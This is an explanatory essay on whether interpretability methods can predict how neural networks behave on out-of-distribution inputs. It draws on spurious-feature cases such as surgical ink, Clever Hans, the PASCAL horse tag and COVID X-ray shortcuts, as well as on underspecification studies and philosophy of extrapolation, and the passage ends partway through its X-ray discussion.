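# Predicting how neural networks behave on unfamiliar inputs from their internal mechanisms

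## What does it mean to predict how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match the known answers for a collection of examples. People then use the network on inputs whose answers aren't yet known. Some of these inputs differ systematically from the training examples, for instance because a hospital has bought a new camera or because users in another country write differently. Networks often do worse on such inputs, and it is hard to predict how much worse.

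Interpretability research studies the computation between a network's input and its output. One hope is that someone who knows how a network arrives at its answers may be able to predict what it will do on inputs unlike any in its training data. Any internal analysis has to improve on the older method, which is to test the network on examples and count its mistakes.

### Spurious features and the tests that miss them

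D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already judged to be cancerous, so ink and cancer appeared together in the photographs. The ink is a spurious feature, a property that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right.

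In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from the training data systematically, and a change in the data between training and use is called a distribution shift. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write this condition as $P_{tr}(X,Y) \neq P_{te}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the right answer, and $P_{tr}$ and $P_{te}$ are their joint probabilities in training and in use. Suppose the skin classifier moves to a clinic where it examines patients before any doctor has marked their lesions with ink. Even if the lesions look the same as the old ones, this is a distribution shift, because the probability of seeing ink next to a cancer has changed.

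Held-out evaluation means scoring a network on in-distribution examples that its developers kept out of training. The held-out photographs have ink in the same places as the rest, so a network that relies on ink will score well on them. A stress test uses inputs chosen or altered to expose a suspected weakness. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. A stratified test scores subgroups separately, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses a new data set that differs in a known way, such as photographs from another camera. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and compares the outputs. Erasing the ink from a photograph and checking whether the diagnosis changes would quickly show whether the network relies on ink, but someone must first suspect that it does.

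A small model that Yu and colleagues take from earlier work shows how strongly ordinary training can favour the spurious feature. Let $X_{inv}$ be a genuine cause, $Y$ the quantity to predict, and $X_{sp}$ a spurious by-product of $Y$:

$$X_{inv} \sim N(0,E^2), \qquad Y = X_{inv} + N(0,E^2), \qquad X_{sp} = Y + N(0,1)$$

The number $E$ belongs to the environment and varies from one hospital to the next, so to speak. The best prediction from both quantities together is

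$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{1+E^2}\,X_{inv} + \frac{E^2}{1+E^2}\,X_{sp}$$

With $E = 3$, this formula puts nine tenths of the weight on the spurious quantity, and its mean squared error is 0.9, against 9 for a predictor that uses only the genuine cause. Anyone choosing by held-out score would therefore pick the first predictor. But if both are used unchanged in an environment with $E = 1/2$, the first has an error of about 0.81 and the second has an error of 0.25, so the second is now better. No one could have detected this reversal by collecting more held-out data from the first environment.

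### The horse that could count

A system shows Clever Hans behaviour when it gives right answers by relying on a spurious feature. The name comes from a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had trained him to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, spell, tell the day of the week for a given date and recognise musical notes. In September 1904 a commission that included a veterinarian and a circus manager concluded that no trickery was involved.

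In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the controlled tests that followed. He showed the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans got 98 per cent of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, but only 8 per cent of 49 when nobody present could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 once the two men knew the result. Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner, since he was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see him and 6 per cent when he could not.

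Von Osten had first offered smaller blinders, and with these it was often unclear whether Hans could see around the edge. Hans answered correctly in 72 per cent of these unclear cases. Von Osten counted them as cases in which the horse could not see, which made it seem that Hans needed no visual signs. A system that depends on a cue can therefore pass a stress test that removes only part of that cue.

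Pfungst found the mechanism by watching the questioners. After posing a problem, they bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped. This let Pfungst predict answers that no earlier session had produced. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When Hans was asked for 3 plus 4 and the questioner stayed bent until 14, he tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials came out the same way. Someone who knew only Hans's long record of correct answers would have had no reason to expect these wrong ones.

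Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, advises that in animal research, a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. The story fits neural networks a little less neatly than its frequent retelling suggests. It is a good example of a mechanism that predicts behaviour under new conditions, but Pfungst worked from behaviour, using well-designed tests and close observation of the surroundings, and never looked inside the horse. Researchers can study a network the same way.

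### One held-out score, many behaviours

The training data is only part of the problem. Work from 2019 and 2020 showed that networks trained on the same data can go wrong in different ways, so two skin classifiers trained on the same inked photographs might make different mistakes.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained it further on natural language inference, the task of labelling whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They repeated this training 100 times on the same data set, MNLI. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the examples. All 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out MNLI examples. The networks also tended to make the same mistakes, and any two of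 them agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, which targets shortcuts that such networks are likely to learn. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This often works in ordinary data but fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the 100 networks scored between 0 and 66.2 per cent, with a mean of 19 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On related pairs built with prepositional phrases, they scored between 4 and 76 per cent.

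Some behaviours were the same in every run. All 100 networks scored 4 per cent or less on passive sentences ("The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers). The held-out score did not indicate which behaviours would vary between runs and which would not.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same 100 networks. Researchers grouped the networks by their results on the word-overlap part of HANS, then by the geometry of their weights, and got essentially the same groups. The networks that used syntax lay in one basin, a region of weight settings with low training error, and those that treated a sentence as a bag of words lay in another. This internal difference matched the difference in OOD behaviour, and held-out accuracy had not revealed it.

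D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with nearly the same held-out performance. They contrast this with structural failures, in which the spurious feature improves held-out accuracy, as with the ink. An underspecified pipeline may be able to return a sound predictor that is just as accurate on held-out data, but nothing in the pipeline favors it, so the result depends on the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training).

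Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In the standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early case counts grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so they can be used to estimate only that difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 10$ and one with $\beta = 0.9$ and $D = 2$ both grow at 0.4 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 48 per cent of the population will be infected at once at the peak of the first disease, and about 12 per cent at the peak of the second.

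The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. On ordinary held-out images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies differed much less on some other tests. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, the spread was only about twice that on ordinary images. The team also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of these had nearly identical calibration (the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right) on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type.

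Held-out accuracy does carry some information about OOD accuracy. Across networks of very different quality, those with higher held-out accuracy often also do better after a distribution shift, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. The experiments of McCoy and D'Amour compare networks with almost equal held-out accuracy, so they concern the variation in OOD accuracy that remains once held-out accuracy is fixed.

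The problem persists in larger and newer models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model using six different seeds. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that scored best on LibriSpeech scored worst. An eight-billion-parameter model with three seeds showed the same pattern on a smaller scale (0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice). This evidence is limited by the small number of seeds and because both models belong to one family. In the same study, a larger and more varied training set reduced the seed's effect on the gaps between demographic groups but did not eliminate it.

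### Lipton on transferability

If test scores don't determine how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, one might look for the missing information in the model itself. Lipton (2016) found in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people's various reasons for wanting interpretable models arise when good performance on a test set is not the same as good results in use. He called one of these reasons transferability. People can apply their skills to unfamiliar situations, and they want some assurance that a model will do so too when its environment changes, or when its own use changes the environment.

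His first example is a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But if doctors used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would lose the treatment that had protected them, and the prediction would become false. Held-out evaluation cannot reveal this, since the held-out patients had all received the old treatment. A person who can read the model's rule about asthma can foresee the harm without data on new patients, provided that they also know how hospitals treat asthma and how that treatment is going to change.

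In Lipton's other two examples, people manipulate the inputs on purpose. Image classifiers that do well on ordinary test images misclassify images with alterations too small for a person to notice. Borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. The credit company FICO built its scores with logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, and gave interpretability as a reason. Anyone who looks at the inputs, including a borrower, can see this weakness, but being able to foresee it evidently hasn't removed it.

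Lipton described what people want from interpretability, but he did not show that any method provides it, and he complained that the word had no agreed technical meaning. A decade later, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that because two models may behave identically while one computes soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts, an account of a model's mechanism could itself count as an evaluation, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their view, many current claims are not.

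### Tools for looking inside

The main tools all work on a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. An internal feature is a direction or a single unit in these activations that responds to a recognisable property, such as ink.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the network's activations. If a probe can distinguish inked photographs from clean ones, information about ink is present at that point in the network. The probe's success doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

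Researchers can address that question with ablation, in which they switch off a component, or fix it at its average value, and see how the output changes. If the diagnosis changes when they ablate the ink feature, the network was using that feature. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the network on two inputs, such as the same lesion with and without ink, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second diagnosis changes to match the first.

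A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that helps to find features. It takes a list of $N$ activations and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary with many more than $N$ entries. People then try to name each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. Lee and colleagues point out that the dictionary depends on the data used to train the autoencoder. This is a drawback when the goal is to predict behaviour on other data.

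A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour. It consists of components and the connections between them. The components may be whole units of the network or entries from an SAE's dictionary. A circuit made of dictionary entries is called a sparse feature circuit, and researchers can edit it to remove a spurious feature.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produces the output, which researchers usually check with ablation and patching. Faithfulness is distinct from predictive value, because an internal pattern might reliably indicate how a network will behave without helping to produce that behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares this to genetics, where studies link red hair with tolerance to painkillers and the link is informative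 whether or not one causes the other.

### What to predict, and from what

"Predicting OOD behaviour" covers at least four tasks. The least demanding is to identify which cue a network uses, such as ink or the lesion itself. A more demanding task is to identify which rule it has learned when several fit the training data equally well, as word overlap and syntax both did for much of MNLI. A third task is to predict which individual answers will be wrong, so that a doctor can review those photographs. A fourth is to predict which of several candidate networks, such as the ten retinal classifiers, will perform best with a new camera.

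Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on ink cannot predict which patients it will misdiagnose without knowing which of them have ink marks. Conversely, someone might use an overall property of the weights to rank ten networks correctly without knowing what any of them has learned.

The difficulty also depends on what the person predicting is allowed to see. Yu and colleagues sort OOD evaluation methods into three levels by their access to test data.

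| Access | What it permits | With the skin classifier |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution data only | Studying the network and its training data for properties that bear on later behaviour | Analysing it on the original photographs, before it leaves the first hospital |
| Unlabelled OOD inputs | Estimating accuracy after the shift, or flagging doubtful answers | Running it on the new clinic's photographs before anyone has a diagnosis |
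| Labelled OOD inputs | Measuring accuracy directly | Comparing its answers with the new clinic's biopsy results |

A forecast is a prediction made without access to the OOD inputs. Li and colleagues try to do this by examining a network's internals only on in-distribution data and predicting which rule it will follow elsewhere, then using OOD data to check the prediction. Monitoring is a prediction made while the network processes an OOD input, based on its activations on that input. Monitoring uses more information and should be easier, but it comes too late to help decide whether to use the network at all. Unlabelled OOD inputs can also be used to estimate performance across a whole data set. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for this task, supplies a trained model, labelled in-distribution examples and unlabelled OOD inputs. The task is to estimate the model's accuracy on the OOD inputs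 or to compute a score that rises and falls with it.

Access matters most when comparing internal analysis with other methods. Someone who has labelled data from the new clinic can count the network's errors, which leaves little to predict. A stress test, such as erasing ink from old photographs, also produces labelled OOD inputs, but it measures the network's errors only on those photographs. Applying the result to a clinic that nobody has yet visited is a forecast, and an analysis of the network's internals has to forecast better than that to be worth the effort.

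## Why should knowing a mechanism tell us about inputs nobody has tried?

A network's weights determine its output on every possible input, so anyone who has an unfamiliar input can run the network on it and see the output. Using an explanation of the network to predict the same output seems to add work without adding information.

This objection is right as long as someone has the inputs, the correct answers and enough time to test. Often at least one of these is missing. The skin classifier's developers don't have the new clinic's photographs until the classifier moves there, and even then they don't have the correct diagnoses. There may also be too many possible inputs to test in the time available. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out that tests of a language model usually cannot be comprehensive,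 because the parts of a request combine in so many ways. Even a network that reads only four whole numbers between 0 and 63 has $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million.

Researchers hope that knowing a network's mechanism can make up for missing evidence about untried inputs. Huang and colleagues describe a common assumption behind this hope, that a model will generalise to a task if and only if it has learned a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for that task. Both directions of this assumption are open to doubt. A network with a bad rule can succeed in a new setting because the cue it relies on happens to stay reliable there. A network that runs a correct algorithm on familiar inputs may do something else on unfamiliar ones, since different inputs can activate different components.

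### Two cues and two networks

A small example shows what knowing a mechanism can and cannot tell us. Suppose the correct label and two cues, $c$ and $s$, each take the value +1 or −1. In the training data, $c$ matches the label 90 per cent of the time and $s$ matches it 98 per cent of the time. Network A outputs the sign of $c + 3s$, which is always the same as $s$ because $3s$ outweighs $c$. Network B outputs $c$. Held-out accuracy is 98 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B.

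Now suppose that in a new setting $s$ matches the label only half the time, while $c$ is as reliable as before. A's accuracy drops to 50 per cent and B's stays at 90. Someone who had read A's weights could have predicted this drop, because A's accuracy always equals the reliability of $s$. A is therefore the better choice only if $s$ is more than 90 per cent reliable.

From the weights, we can predict that A will fail if $s$ becomes unreliable. To predict whether A will fail in a new setting, we also need to know how $s$ will behave there, and the weights don't contain that information. It depends on how doctors use their pens, or on whatever else ties the cue to the label.

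A tester could also discover that A follows $s$ without reading the weights. If the two cues make their errors independently, they disagree on about 116 of every 1,000 held-out examples, and A's answer matches $s$ on all 116. Sorting the examples by cue would reveal this, but the tester must already have thought of $s$. The cues in this example come labelled, whereas nobody has a list of the properties a real image classifier might be using. Internal analysis is most likely to be worth the effort if it can help to write that list.

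### Relations that survive a change

The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation fits this case well. Woodward (1997) argues that explanations trace patterns of counterfactual dependence, or how one thing would change if another did. The relations in an explanation must in principle support interventions, so that changing the cause would change the effect. They must also be invariant, which means that they continue to hold while various other things change. Invariance is a weaker requirement than being a law of nature. It comes in degrees, as Woodward (2000) stresses, and a generalisation can be invariant even if it has exceptions or holds only for a limited time and place.

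A's accuracy depends on how $s$ relates to A's answer and how $s$ relates to the correct label. The first relation depends only on the weights, which stay fixed after training, so it survives a change of clinic, camera or patients. The second lasts only as long as the habits that produced it. The figure of 98 per cent reflects both relations, so it is no more stable than the second. Someone who separates them knows to check the second when the inputs change.

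Hitchcock and Woodward measure the depth of an explanation by its range of invariance. An explanation becomes deeper by covering other possible properties of the object under study, not by applying to many different objects. OOD prediction requires this kind of generality, since the network stays the same and the inputs change. "A answers with $s$" is deeper in this sense than "A is right 98 per cent of the time", because it holds for every combination of the two cues, while the claim about accuracy holds only when the cues go together as they did in training. But A has only four possible inputs, and Woodward's account does not guarantee that a network with billions of weights has a comparably short description that holds so widely.

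### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists and social scientists have faced a similar problem for much longer. Toxicologists knew that aflatoxins, a group of poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats, but they couldn't ethically run an experiment to find out whether the same was true of people. The philosopher Daniel Steel built much of his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* around this case. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews the book with research on language models in mind, and thinks that many difficulties in that research are really questions about the limits of extrapolation.

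Steel rejects the simplest policy, which is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. That policy makes extrapolation easier the less one knows about the two populations. It would also have given contradictory advice about aflatoxins, because researchers found that they cause cancer in rats but did not find this in mice. A shared mechanism could justify extrapolating from rats to humans, but establishing that they share one seems to require knowing how aflatoxins act in humans, and anyone who knows that does not need the rat studies. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

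His solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal. They then compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter, preferably at a late stage through which any effect has to pass. If that stage looks the same in both, differences at earlier stages did not block the effect. For example, mice, rats and humans metabolise aflatoxins similarly in the first phase, but in the second phase only mice neutralise the poison very effectively. Researchers could see some of this in human cells in the laboratory, so they concluded that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse without tracing the whole process in a living person.

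Steel draws a modest conclusion from such a comparison. As Russo (2009) describes it in *Comparative process tracing*, we may infer that the factor promotes the outcome in the target population if at least some of its members have an undisrupted mechanism. This inference gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so it is not enough for a forecast that A will fall to 50 per cent.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, raises a more serious difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of extrapolation. In attributive extrapolation, the possible cause and the effect have already occurred in the target, and the question is whether one caused the other. When toxicologists asked about aflatoxins, for example, people had already eaten them and some had developed liver cancer, but it was uncertain whether aflatoxins or hepatitis B had caused it. In predictive extrapolation, neither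 the cause nor the effect has occurred yet. Khosrowi's example is a plan to hand out insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people use them for fishing. Before anyone has distributed nets in a region, statistical data from that region can't show what people would do with them. Forecasting how a network will behave under new conditions is predictive in the same way, because there are no data from those conditions to examine.

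Extrapolating from a network's old inputs to new ones is easier in one respect than extrapolating from rats to humans. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ: how common the values of a variable are, how strongly one variable affects another, and which variables affect which. A rat and a human can differ at all three. A network moved to a second clinic keeps the same weights and connections, so nothing inside it has changed at the second or third level. But the world around the network can still change at every level, and new inputs may send activity through parts of the network that the old inputs hardly used.

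The circle still reappears, because forecasting A's accuracy requires knowing the reliability of $s$ in the new setting. Measuring that reliability takes labelled examples from the new setting, which would make the analysis unnecessary. One way out is to gather partial information about the target, and Khosrowi recommends qualitative evidence. One can ask people in the region whether they would hang up the nets or fish with them, and test the insecticide on local mosquitoes. For the skin classifier, one can phone the new clinic and ask whether its doctors draw on patients before photographing them. The answer may be enough to stop the deployment, but only for someone who knows that the classifier relies on ink.

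### When the numbers carry over

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a mathematical theory of when such an inference is valid, under the name transportability. The researcher draws a diagram of which variables affect which, and marks every variable whose behaviour might differ between the two settings. The theory then determines whether one can compute the effect in the new setting from experiments in the old one together with whatever observations the new one allows. In the simplest case one can, and the formula is

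$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here $do(x)$ means that someone sets $x$ by intervention, $z$ is a variable that differs between the settings, and the asterisk marks probabilities in the new setting. Khosrowi illustrates the same kind of reweighting with schools. Suppose smaller classes help more when teachers are better. To predict the effect of smaller classes in a second district, we take the effect at each level of teacher quality from the first district and weight it by how common that level is in the second.

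The same reasoning applies to networks A and B. We can divide the held-out examples into those where $s$ matches the label and those where it doesn't. A is right on every example in the first group and wrong on every example in the second, so in the new setting, where each group makes up half the examples, its accuracy is $1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5$, or 50 per cent. B scores 90 per cent in both groups if the cues err independently, so its accuracy stays at 90 per cent. This calculation used only test scores for subgroups, not the networks' weights. But we needed a reason to divide by $s$, and we need a reason to believe that the score within each group will be the same in the new setting. Knowing the mechanism can provide both. It can also compensate for a shortage of data, since only about 20 of 1,000 held-out examples fall into the second group.

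All of this depends on the diagram being right. Khosrowi gives the example of extra lessons, which help pupils in one district but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. Reweighting by the number of pupils who take extra lessons would make the prediction worse, because the effect has changed sign. An intervention can also alter the system it enters. Trott describes Steel's case of a Malaysian village where an irrigation project allowed two rice crops a year. Everyone gained at first, but landowners then found that the quicker harvests made it worthwhile to rent machines, and the poorest villagers lost wages. Using Lipton's pneumonia model could likewise change the system it makes predictions about.

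Scientists disagree about how much of their ordinary extrapolation rests on mechanisms. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* quotes prominent advocates of evidence-based medicine, who usually put their trust in trials, saying that doctors need to understand the disease process to judge whether a trial applies to a patient too old or too sick to have taken part. Russo replies, in effect, that people routinely apply trial results to a wider population without comparing any mechanisms. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls Steel's account the best available but suggests that some extrapolation does without process tracing. So a mechanism may be one good reason to trust a result elsewhere, but not the only one.

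### Many explanations of one network

So far the example has assumed that there is a single mechanism to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the units in each circuit can be labelled as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one network, most of them incompatible with one another.

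The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each might be running. A place counted as a perfect match if changing the activations there altered the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So this causal test, which many researchers regard as the strictest available, did not identify a single explanation either.

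When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as networks learned more logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates. These are toy networks, and larger ones trained on richer data may have fewer rival explanations. The researchers accept this possibility but think someone would have to demonstrate it. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

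Whether it matters that an explanation isn't unique depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts well and lets people control the system. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but lead to identical predictions, so an engineer may use either. XOR has only four basic inputs, and all the surviving explanations give the same predictions for them.

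Researchers who have checked explanations only on familiar inputs may not be able to tell which one will hold on new inputs. For example, one person might explain network A as "answers with $s$" and another as "answers with the sign of $c + 3s$". Both are right about all four combinations of cues, so no test on those combinations can separate them. But if a new camera fails to record $s$, which then reaches the network as 0, the first explanation gives no forecast, while the second correctly predicts that A will follow $c$ and score 90 per cent. Network A has only two weights, so anyone can check which explanation is right. In a large network, the forecast may depend on the choice between two explanations that fit equally well, and evidence from familiar data can't settle that choice.

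### Proofs that cover every input

The strongest reason to think that knowing a mechanism tells us about untried inputs would be a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much weight each item in the input gets. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

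Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs would prove that figure, but it takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and soon becomes impossible for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues therefore looked at how the networks work. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next one down, then copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Using part of this knowledge, they proved from a much smaller set of cases, each with at most three distinct numbers, that a network was right on at least 95 per cent of inputs on average. That proof took about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer.

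Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. One that avoided going through every combination of three numbers took about $2^{21}$ operations, but it guaranteed only 70 per cent. The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful values possible, whereas ordinary ablation would switch those parts off. Among proofs of the same length, more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way of grading explanations, because an accurate explanation yields a tight guarantee and a simple one yields a short proof.

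Guarantees are hard to get because the small errors left by an incomplete explanation add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the total possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect this to be a problem in practice for networks with more layers, and their own guarantees cover only tiny models. Even with better mathematics, a proof of accuracy would still need an exact statement of the correct answer for every input. Such a statement exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write one for deciding which photographs show a cancer.

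### The true mechanism, or any sign that works

If the true mechanism is hard to pin down and harder to prove things about, perhaps we shouldn't insist on finding it. Li and colleagues relate this idea to an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the concepts in a good theory refer to real things that act on the world, while instrumentalists hold that theories are tools for predicting observations. In interpretability, a realist wants the computation that produces the output, but an instrumentalist will accept any internal pattern that reliably correlates with the behaviour. Li and colleagues side with the instrumentalists. In their experiments with strings of parentheses, some of the internal patterns that predicted a rule actually worked against it.

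Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, defend a similar position with an analogy from medicine. Doctors used cholesterol levels to anticipate heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body processes fats. Chou and colleagues want similar markers for networks. They define a marker as any number that can be calculated from a network's weights and in-distribution data and that indicates how the network may fail on other data. Their markers describe the geometry of a network's activations. They cite Méloux and colleagues as one reason to doubt that reverse engineering will supply usable diagnostics.

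By Woodward's standard, a marker alone explains nothing, because intervening on it may not change the network's behavior as expected. For example, one pattern predicts a rule but works against it, so removing the pattern would strengthen the rule. An instrumentalist can accept this, since the aim was to predict which networks would fail, not to repair them. A hospital choosing between ten retinal classifiers may only need prediction.

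The realist has a better argument, about prediction itself. Researchers learn that a marker works by observing it in many networks under certain shifts. Applying it to a different kind of network or shift is a further extrapolation, so the extrapolator's circle applies again. The correlation between marker and failure could be as local as the one between ink and cancer. Someone who understands why the marker accompanies failure has some idea of when it will stop doing so.

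The two approaches also need different evidence. Cholesterol became a useful sign because doctors could compare large numbers of patients. Li and colleagues trained 270 networks for their parentheses experiment, and they acknowledge that such conditions may not hold for models in real use. A company with one very large model has no population to compare it with, unless markers from smaller models carry over. By contrast, researchers can look for a mechanism in a single network, as Gross and colleagues did before checking their account against the other 150.

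## Can looking inside a network reveal that it relies on the wrong cue?

Network A's two cues were labelled, but with a real image classifier someone first has to work out what the cues might be. Finding a cue that nobody suspects is harder than confirming a suspected one, such as surgical ink. A stress test may confirm a suspected cue as well as an internal analysis would.

### The tag on the horse photographs

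One such unsuspected cue turned up in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied two classifiers that recognised horses very well in test images: a deep neural network and an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches.

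The researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It takes the classifier's output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a part of it. If $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance that $j$ has already received, then unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For example, if a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 to the first input and 2 to the second. The pixel scores add up to the output score, and people can view them as a heatmap.

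The neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, and no one had noticed. The researchers then edited some pictures to test whether the tag affected the classifiers' answers. Cutting it out weakened the Fisher vector classifier's answer but hardly changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

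This method uses the classifier's internal computation, but it produces a map of the input and doesn't identify any internal feature. Distinguishing input heatmaps from internal features is useful because they have failed in different ways in later experiments.

Finding the right heatmaps to look at among thousands takes a person a long time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups heatmaps automatically. It computes a heatmap for each image of a class and shrinks them all to the same small size. Spectral clustering then links similar heatmaps and uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from those links. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups. A person then inspects a few groups, each of which may correspond to a different way of reaching the answer.

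SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs. One centred on the horse and rider, one on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of riding, and two on the source tag, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones. SpRAy also found a wrong cue in the neural network, which had looked sound. That network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs at the borders, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The team had missed this when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

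The aeroplane case is good evidence that an analysis can find a cue nobody suspected, in a network that had passed a manual check. But SpRAy would have shown a group of heatmaps centred on wings in the same way, so a person still had to decide that padding was a bad reason to answer "aeroplane".

### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

Several teams reported networks that could accurately detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positive images were 408 X-rays that an online repository had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore separated the COVID patients from the others perfectly. A tester could check network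 A on held-out examples where the two cues disagreed, but this dataset had no such examples.

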